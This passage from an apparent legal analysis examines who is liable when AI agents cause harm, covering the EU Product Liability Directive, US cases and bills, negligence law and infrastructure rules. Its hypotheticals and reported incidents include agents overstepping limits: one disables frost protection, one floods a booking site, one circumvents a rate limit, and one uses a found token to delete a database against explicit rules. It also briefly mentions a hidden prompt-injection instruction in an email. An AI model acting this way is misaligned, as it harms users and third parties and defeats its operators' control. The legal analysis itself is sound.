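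Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. This is because people may legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour (Recital 32). Under the same recital, manufacturers remain liable for harm caused by a product they designed "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". If the agent had learned over the autumn that the teacher always approved cuts to the gas bill, that history would not excuse the vendor.

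Weak cybersecurity can also be a defect. An email about energy prices might have contained a hidden instruction from an attacker to switch off the frost protection. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to manipulate, the attacker's contribution to the damage would not reduce the vendor's liability under Article 13. But carelessness by the teacher, such as ignoring a security update, could reduce her claim.

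Under Recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This provision is for mass-produced goods, but it could matter more for software. Thousands of households may run the same version of an agent, so one successful claim could make the others much easier. The vendor would probably reply that each household's agent has different memories and permissions, and sometimes that would be a good answer.

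### Evidence and presumptions

To prove her case, the teacher can point to the flood damage to her house and perhaps a list of notifications on her phone, but the vendor holds the logs, the test results and any complaints from other customers.

Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present technical material in an easily understandable way, which may mean compiling new documents instead of handing over a million lines of logs. The vendor can also request evidence from the teacher, such as the exact instructions she gave.

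Article 10 then allows the court to presume certain facts. It must presume that the agent was defective in three situations:

- the vendor fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires
- the agent breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

The second presumption will be of limited use for a while, because most of the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply yet. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet either, and would not cover most household agents anyway.

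The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, like the one in *Escola*. An agent's misbehaviour is seldom so clear, and an agent that follows its instructions too literally can look as if it is working. The teacher would call letting the pipes freeze in January a malfunction, but the vendor could answer that she asked for lower bills and the agent lowered them.

Article 10(4) may therefore be her best route. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage. The court must then presume whichever of the two she couldn't prove. Under recital 48, she doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation hard to prove. Once a defect is established, Article 10(3) also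 presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect, as burst pipes are of a failure to prevent freezing.

The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions. The recitals reject a general reversal of the burden of proof, so a teacher who can show only that an agent was running when her pipes burst would still lose.

### Updates, defences and contracts

Liability for an ordinary product depends mainly on its condition when it left the manufacturer. A bottler can escape liability by proving that the bottle probably cracked after it was sold. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

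Control is defined broadly, so a manufacturer has it for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can usually change the agent at any time, so it can't escape liability by proving that the dangerous behaviour first appeared six months after the sale. Recital 50 specifically mentions defects that arise later through machine-learning algorithms.

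The Directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer may be liable if it fails to supply one that was necessary for safety. It is not liable if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm that agents cause during testing. Another defence applies if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

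The most controversial defence covers development risks. Under Article 11(1)(e), the manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so the manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

For software, this defence weakens over time because the relevant period includes the whole time the product remains within the manufacturer's control. If a paper published in November showed household agents disabling safety functions to save money, the vendor could hardly claim in January that the problem was undiscoverable, even if the agent had gone on sale a year earlier.

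Countries can restrict or drop the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Under Article 18, a country could remove the defence specifically for agents if it showed a proportionate public-interest reason and notified the Commission first.

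A company cannot avoid this liability through its terms of service. Article 15 bars contracts and national laws from excluding or limiting a company's liability to the injured person, and recital 56 rules out financial caps. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's approach, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. But the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA also points out, so Article 15 would not invalidate a term that leaves those losses with the customer.

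### Which damage the Directive covers

Only natural persons can claim for their own damage. Article 6 limits that damage to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for professional purposes, and to data used even partly for professional purposes.

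| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The floor | Yes | It is private property |
| The piano | Yes, if she also plays it for pleasure | The exclusion covers only property with an exclusively professional use |
| Family photographs | Yes | They are private data |
| Recordings she uses in lessons | No | Any professional use excludes data, under recital 22 |
| Fees for lessons cancelled because the piano is ruined | Probably | They are a material loss that results from damage to covered property |
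| €300 the agent pays to the wrong gas supplier | No | It is pure economic loss |

The teacher could recover the cost of restoring her photographs unless she has a free backup. Compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law. The 1985 rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the new rules remove this deductible.

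Privacy violations and discrimination do not create a claim on their own either. The merchants in the refund case would get nothing under the Directive, since they lost only money. The Directive still allows these victims to sue on other grounds, such as contract or negligence.

Claimants have three years to sue after they discover, or should have discovered, the damage, the defect and the responsible company. A long-stop limit of ten years also applies, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

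### Which agents and countries are ready

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or go into service there, after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 regime, but many agents will soon be changed enough to come under the new rules. Under recital 40, an AI system counts as newly supplied if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. A routine bug fix would not do that, but replacing the underlying model might, depending on whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that any substantial modification or update after 8 December 2026 may bring a product under the new rules, which is too broad because an update counts only if it substantially modifies the product.

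Member states also have to transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known public progress.

Germany has since passed its law, as the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed. The Bundestag voted on 8 October, the date Hausding (2026) had announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

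The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. If the piano teacher lived in Graz and bought a new agent in mid-December, she would have to sue under Austria's existing product liability act, which defines a product as a movable physical thing or energy. A court would interpret that act in line with the Directive as far as its wording allowed. If that was not enough, she might have to seek compensation for her floor from the Austrian state for missing the deadline, which would be slow.

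### Product or service in the United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, and no general rule settles whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product primarily as tangible personal property and excludes services. Other things, such as electricity, can count if people buy and use them much as they do tangible property.

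Courts have been wary of extending product liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide after readers relied on it and became seriously ill. The court suggested, however, that software that fails to work as intended might be different. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey's product liability statute.

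The best-known ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as inadequate age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, and she let a claim continue against Google as an alleged component supplier.

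Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The ruling came at an early stage, when a court must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and what it expresses should help people harmed by agents more than people harmed by chatbots. A chatbot's design is difficult to separate from what it tells a teenager, whereas an agent expresses very little when it switches off a boiler or deletes files. However, many companies supply agents as a continuing service, so defendants can argue that an agent is a service rather than a product, and pointing to the app's design doesn't answer that argument.

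### Two American proposals

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would avoid the classification problem by defining every AI system it covers as a product. It would allow four claims against a developer:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
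3. The system did not live up to an express promise.
4. The system was in an unreasonably dangerous, defective condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

Only the last claim is strict liability in the usual sense, because it applies even if the developer took all possible care. For the design claim, the victim normally must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. The piano teacher could propose, as the alternative, an agent that asks before changing a safety setting. For the warning claim, she would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

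The strict liability claim depends on the system's condition at sale or distribution. This could be a serious limit for agents that keep learning afterwards. European law largely avoids it by holding manufacturers responsible for as long as they control the system. The bill does not explain when a condition counts as defective under this claim. Its detailed rules on alternative designs refer to the first claim, so a court would have to decide whether they also apply to this fourth claim.

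In other respects the bill is broader than the Directive. It defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, which might cover the merchants in the refund case. But merchants that are companies may be unable to sue. Although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", its enforcement section allows only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general to bring claims.

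Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Otherwise, a court would generally dismiss them if the developer was before the court and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. The bill would also ban contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Some senators also want criminal liability for the makers and users of AI involved in hacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

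The Future of Life Institute bill covers a narrower range of systems. It applies to models that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill treats the company behind such a model as its manufacturer, even if the company delivers the model as a service. In the piano teacher's case, the main target would therefore be the laboratory, whereas under the Directive it would be the vendor. The vendor would share liability only to the extent that its own conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm.

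Under the bill, a laboratory could avoid liability as the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompt writing, and deployment within the limits the laboratory described would not be enough. The bill would also void contracts in which customers promise to cover the laboratory's liability.

To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider its testing, its security and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. A stop button that nobody could use in practice would not protect the developer from liability. Developers would have to keep relevant records for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The bill does not define recoverable damage, so claims for purely financial loss would still depend on each state's law, which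 often excludes them.

### Unpredictability as a defect

Developers have a reasonable objection to treating every unexpected act by an agent as a defect. Customers buy an agent because it can find its own way to a goal, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do. If each unexpected act is a defect, then every agent is defective, and the developer becomes an insurer against whatever happens. The law does not treat other products this way. A medicine is not automatically defective because it has a rare side effect, nor is a knife defective because it is sharp. Developers can add that the public knows AI systems make strange mistakes, and so is not entitled to expect perfect behaviour.

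Supporters of strict liability reply that if everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, a company that connects one to a boiler has even more reason to limit what the agent can do. They can cite recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The Future of Life Institute bill is firmer and bars the defence that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The US Senate bill includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" in its definition of design, but the same definition also refers to "intended or known" characteristics, which gives defendants room to argue.

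Recital 32 does not settle the matter in Europe, because the law also provides a development-risk defence. According to recital 59, some countries may consider that defence an undue limit on protection. Whether recital 32 and the defence conflict depends on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is this agent's tendency to disable frost protection when someone asks for lower bills, perhaps no test could have revealed it. But if the defect is that the vendor gave an unpredictable system unrestricted control of a boiler, anyone could have discovered it before the sale.

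An older case favours the second description. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the development-risk defence to a mineral water bottle that had exploded, because the danger of exploding bottles was already known, even though the producer might have been unable to detect the flaw in that bottle. By analogy, a vendor that knows agents sometimes misbehave could not rely on its failure to predict one incident. The analogy is imperfect, because the court was dealing with a manufacturing fault in one bottle and reserved the defence for design faults. An agent's misbehaviour looks more like a design fault, since copies of an agent don't have individual manufacturing flaws.

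Developers would like courts to judge an agent by its overall record, since one that floods one home in 100,000 may be more careful than most house-sitters. Claimants will focus on the one night when it switched off the heating. The Directive's test is loose enough for both arguments, but when a bottle explodes, courts do not usually accept the safety of the other 99,999 as a defence.

In many cases the victim can point to a specific design flaw instead of proving that unpredictability itself is a defect. The teacher can point to a missing confirmation step, and a customer whose agent used a stolen password can point to missing access controls. These are ordinary design complaints, and they also meet the American requirement of a reasonable alternative design. Basing liability on such flaws seems better than treating the whole technology as defective, because developers can fix them.

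Some accidents will not fit the definition of a defect. An agent might take twenty steps that are each harmless but together cause a disaster, and no sensible set of limits would have excluded the combination. Traynor's argument about spreading the cost would still support making the developer pay, but it applies to any harm a product causes, defective or not. Product liability law has never covered all such harm, so the victim may well lose.

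The argument from control has its own weakness, because a vendor doesn't choose every task, tool and permission. The Directive partly deals with this through its test of foreseeable use. A maker can foresee that a customer will ask a household agent to save money, but can less easily foresee that a business will give the same agent an administrator password and leave it unsupervised for a month. If the agent is reasonably safe for any use its maker could foresee, the business that took the risk is not liable under the Directive merely for using it.

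## The agent as a service that a business provides

A business can cause a lot of harm with an agent it did not make, but product liability law hardly applies to such a business or to its customers' financial losses. The alternative is to treat what the agent does for customers as the business's own act. Contract law, consumer law and the duty of care then determine whether the business has to pay.

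A wedding planner might buy an AI agent from a software vendor to answer clients and find venues. The agent wrongly tells one client that the €1,500 deposit on a lakeside hall is refundable until May, and she loses the money when she cancels in April. While looking for a free Saturday at a barn for another client, the agent sends the barn's booking site two million requests over a weekend. The site goes down, and the barn loses €4,000 in bookings. The client who lost her deposit had a contract with the planner, but the barn's owner did not.

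### Why the business should answer

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, so it should be liable for a machine's errors too. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI even where the AI was worse, because its mistakes would cost them nothing. The planner saved an assistant's wages by using the agent, and also chose what it could do and how closely to watch it.

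Prifti, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, argues that building an AI system still takes enough individual skill to resemble a service. The paper traces strict liability to mass production. A factory can turn out thousands of identical goods, so the law can judge it by the result. The law instead judges a surgeon on whether they worked with proper care, because they can't guarantee the same result every time.

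This argument is less convincing now for developers, because a vendor can sell the same agent to thousands of planners and EU law now treats software as a product even when customers use it online. The argument works better for deployers. Two planners can buy identical agents, and only one of them may think to limit how often the agent contacts a website. In the IAPP analysis, Petruta Pirvan similarly notes that results depend on the data, the setting and the people who operate the system.

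Advice is also easier to treat as a service than as a product. In a 2021 case that Prifti cites, an Austrian newspaper recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the tip and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The client who lost her deposit would face the same obstacle under product liability law, which also excludes financial loss, so she would need a claim in contract or negligence.

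### What the contracts say

The planner has one contract with the vendor and another with the client, and they are likely to be very different.

A vendor typically promises access to the agent, minimum availability, reasonable security and software that works broadly as its documentation describes. It seldom promises that the agent will give correct answers or complete a task. The standard terms usually make the customer responsible for instructions, permissions and checking the output. They also tend to exclude liability for lost profits and cap the vendor's other liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. For a customer who pays €50 a month, that cap is €600.

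The planner has less freedom to limit its liability to the client. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to serve consumers with reasonable care and skill, and the business cannot contract out of this duty. Under EU law, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. A statement on the planner's website that the assistant "may make mistakes" would therefore probably not defeat the client's claim. The planner could owe the client €1,500 and recover at most €600 from the vendor.

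A contract claim also helps the client because she may not have to prove carelessness. If the planner promised a particular result, failing to deliver it is a breach. German law presumes that a business that breached a contract was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The barn has no contract with the planner, so it can't rely on these rules.

### How a negligence claim works

Without a contract, a victim usually has to prove negligence, which has four elements.

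The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care. A business's duty to its customer is rarely in doubt. Whether the planner owed a duty to the barn is much less certain, because many legal systems restrict claims by strangers who have lost only money.

The defendant must then have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable business would. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

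B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If it costs the planner €100 a year to limit the agent's requests, and without a limit there is a 5% chance each year of causing a €4,000 loss, the expected loss is €200 and the planner should have set the limit. At a 1% chance the expected loss is €40, and leaving out the limit would not be careless. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, and for a new kind of agent nobody has a reliable figure for P. But the formula shows why a judge would ask what the planner knew about such agents and how cheaply they could have been restrained.

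The breach must also have caused the harm. The planner might argue that the spring rush would have brought down the barn's fragile site that weekend anyway. Finally, the victim must have suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. Foreseeability complicates several of these steps, particularly when an agent does something new.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a business's liability for its AI involves a chatbot rather than an agent. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, even after travelling. The chatbot's reply also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week. The airline later admitted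 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ruled for Moffatt, an Air Canada customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers applied the test for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had not taken reasonable care over the statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

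Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. Schneier attributes those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that the airline never properly explained. Rivers answered that a chatbot is part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

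The decision gives less support for its finding of carelessness. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers cited no evidence about how the airline had tested it. He found a lack of reasonable care largely because the chatbot's answer was misleading and the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one page of its site over another. This comes close to liability without fault. A court that had heard from the airline's engineers might have been more reluctant to reach the same conclusion.

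Rivers also did not decide whether a disclaimer would have worked. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but failed to submit them. In an email discussion among legal academics, archived as *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), one participant doubted that such terms would have survived against a consumer. Another, Steve Hedley, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today also cautions that the tribunal is not a court, but reads the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

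The wedding client could use almost the same reasoning. With an agent, the business might instead be the one seeking money. If Air Canada's chatbot had been able to make payments, it might have sent Moffatt the refund, and the airline would have had to try to get it back.

### Google's AI summaries

A German case involves a much larger business, Google, and a victim who was not its customer. In January 2026 a Munich publishing house found that Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) when people typed the publisher's name. Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary above the search results, then described the publisher as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps. The AI had confused it with unrelated companies. The first source cited in the summary, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

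The publisher complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar summary. On 28 May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats a search engine that only lists other people's pages as an indirect interferer, which has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The court put Google in the stricter category of direct interferer because the overview used its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

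Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the possibility of disproving a statement does not normally free anyone from liability for it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them. It also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue over a falsehood that took some investigation to expose. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the false claims.

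Schneier reports the court as holding that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The phrase, which made the ruling famous, comes from a later part of the judgment, where the court weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. The court reasoned that an opinion produced by an algorithm reflects no person's conviction and so deserves less protection. The remark weakened one of Google's defences, but Google was liable because the statements were its own.

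The case is also a limited precedent for compensation. An injunction of this kind does not require fault, and the publisher did not ask for damages, which normally require intent or negligence under German law. The ruling is an interim one from a court of first instance, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

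Other German courts have moved in the same direction. Vetrugno lists a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle, a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a decision in Hamm that the Federal Court of Justice may review. Vetrugno's conclusion that any company using a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for the system's output is too broad. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided for Google in a dispute over AI summaries that pointed shoppers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that those summaries stayed close to the linked pages, and that the court held Google had not used the perfume maker's trademarks for its own advertising. The two cases raised different legal questions, so both rulings can be right.

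The Munich reasoning is harder to apply to the wedding planner, because Google both built its AI and offered it to the public, while the planner only offers the agent and has no influence over its algorithms. A court could still attribute the agent's false statements to the planner, since clients saw them as the planner's own, but the argument from control applies at least as strongly to the vendor.

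### The FTC's refusal to blame the tool

In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, gave the clearest official statement of this position. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, because companies can use it to escape responsibility. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He saw no need for new laws until existing ones proved insufficient, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

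Ferguson also said that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what it had been told, but this is not always true. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database, all in about nine seconds. The agent broke the explicit safety rules the company had given it but never exceeded the access that the token allowed. Ferguson's conclusion can still hold, because a person left the token where the agent could find it, but a company's responsibility would then rest on the access it gave rather than on its instructions.

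His record suggests a fairly narrow view of liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a company should not be liable merely because customers could misuse a tool with lawful uses. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. On the same day as his Rytr dissent, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. By that standard, a vendor that called a risky agent "fully reliable" would face more legal risk than one that was honest about the agent's risks.

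Five days after the speech, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry also covers METR, which evaluates AI models, and reportedly agents that operated outside their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan believes that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard requiring businesses to keep detailed logs of who authorised what. This seems premature because, as Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court ruling yet backs Ferguson's remarks. The remarks also do little for individual victims, who cannot sue under the FTC Act.

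### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had tried to help victims who must prove fault. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have left each country's negligence law in place but changed the rules of evidence in two ways.

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the developer or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence if the claim was plausible and the claimant had made reasonable efforts to get the evidence from the defendant. The court would have presumed that a defendant that refused the order had breached its duty of care.

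It can be very hard to show that a company's carelessness, such as poor testing, made an AI system produce a particular output. Under Article 4, the court would have presumed this link if the claimant proved the carelessness, showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and proved that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

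Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, and any type of loss that national law compensates, so the barn could have used it in a country that allows such claims. But the planner's agent is not high-risk, so Article 3 would not have given the barn access to the logs. Under Article 4, the barn would not have had to prove how a missing limit led to two million requests, which is the easy part of its case, but it would still have had to prove that the planner was careless.

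The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would abandon the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Legal 500. Stanciuc links the decision to a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The subject returned after the agent incidents of summer 2026. On 22 October the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in a European Parliament debate, which ended without a vote on the directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The Greens also want new liability rules. The centre-right opposes more regulation, but Axel Voss, one of its German members, is among the members who see gaps in the law, and he has criticised how the Commission enforces the AI Act. In the week before the debate, Henna Virkkunen,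 the Commission's executive vice-president, had repeatedly said that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, as Jahangir reported.

Virkkunen's answer may be right about preventing harm, but the Act gives victims no claim for compensation, and the Munich court had to decide the publisher's case under German civil law instead.

### Italy's version

Italy has legislated without waiting for the EU. Its Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 has been in force since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*. The decree gives injured people access to an AI system's technical documentation and presumes a causal link between a violation and the damage. Injured people can also sue in a court near their home and claim directly against the liable party's insurer.

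The decree's disclosure rule and its presumption come from the abandoned directive, but in the June draft that Legal 500 analysed, the presumption depended on a breach of the AI Act's rules instead of carelessness in general. This makes the presumption easier to apply, since a missing log is easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care. It also covers fewer cases, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started yet, and even when they do, an agent that plans weddings will have few duties to breach.

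The right to sue the insurer is also limited, because it helps victims only if the business is insured. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* noted in July that the draft did not require anyone to buy insurance. A victim of an uninsured start-up could claim only against the start-up.

### Strangers and careful businesses

The service approach covers purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's and the wedding client's, which product liability leaves out. It also lets customers claim against the business they paid, as they would expect.

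It works much less well for the barn, which has to prove that a stranger was careless in running software someone else built. The useful logs may be on the vendor's servers. If the barn sues the vendor instead, the vendor can reply that it never dealt with the barn and that the planner should have set a limit. The outcome will also vary across the EU because negligence law differs by country, and Pirvan cites this variation as a reason to revive the directive.

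A more basic difficulty is that negligence law would leave the barn to bear its €4,000 loss if everybody had been careful. Suppose the planner had tested the agent, limited its requests and checked on it every evening, but the agent had got around the limit by sending its requests through several outside services. The planner would have taken reasonable care, and perhaps the vendor would have too.

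Defenders of negligence reply that courts have long adapted the standard of care to new technology. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the chatbot decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand's court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A judge could likewise find that an industry has been too slow to adopt request limits and confirmation steps. Each publicised incident also makes the next one harder to excuse, so a planner who gives an agent unlimited access in 2027 will have a weaker defence than one who did so in 2024.

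This is a good answer to the complaint that negligence law is out of date. It helps less with the careful planner, unless courts raise the standard so high that any misbehaviour counts as carelessness, which would amount to strict liability. Courts also adapt only when somebody sues. Moffatt waited 15 months for $812.02, even though the tribunal was designed to be cheap and a screenshot proved most of the case. The barn's owner would need an expert to explain two million requests, and might reasonably decide that suing for €4,000 was not worth it.

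## The agent as a component of critical infrastructure

Laws on critical infrastructure treat an AI agent as one more component that can fail. If a town's water stops, its hospitals and fire crews need it back within hours, and winning a lawsuit two years later would help them little. These laws therefore put duties on the operator that provides the service, and increasingly on the few technology suppliers that many operators share.

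### Why regulate the operator

Suppose a water utility that serves 180,000 people buys an agent to manage its maintenance schedule. The vendor has never seen the pumping stations, but the utility's engineers know which pump has no backup and which alarm gives the only warning that a district is losing pressure. They can block the agent's access to that alarm, or fit a mechanical cut-off that no software can override.

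The operator's duties also don't depend on how anyone describes the agent. Under the AI Act, a vendor may avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its documents, but the utility still has to keep the water running whether a pump stops because of an agent, a hacker or a flood.

Regulating operators alone works less well when hundreds of them rely on the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. An AI laboratory that updates a model could likewise change the behaviour of thousands of agents overnight.

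Suppose ten water utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten agents fail that day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If all ten agents use the same model and fail only when the model does, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so no single utility has much reason to care about the difference, but it matters to a government that has to find water tankers for ten towns at once.

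### NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important services, covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It generally applies to organisations with 50 or more employees, and to some smaller ones.

Article 21 of the EU's NIS2 Directive requires essential and important entities, which include many utilities, to manage security risks through measures such as access control, backups and plans for handling incidents. It doesn't mention agents, but a utility would struggle to justify letting a scheduling agent silence alarms. The utility must also consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, including how it develops software. This covers the agent's vendor but not necessarily the laboratory that developed the vendor's model, because the laboratory supplies the vendor, not the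 utility.

Under Article 20, the utility's management must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must allow managers to be held liable for breaching these duties. For the most important operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to others. The rule applies even when there is no attacker, so it is well suited to autonomous misbehaviour by an agent.

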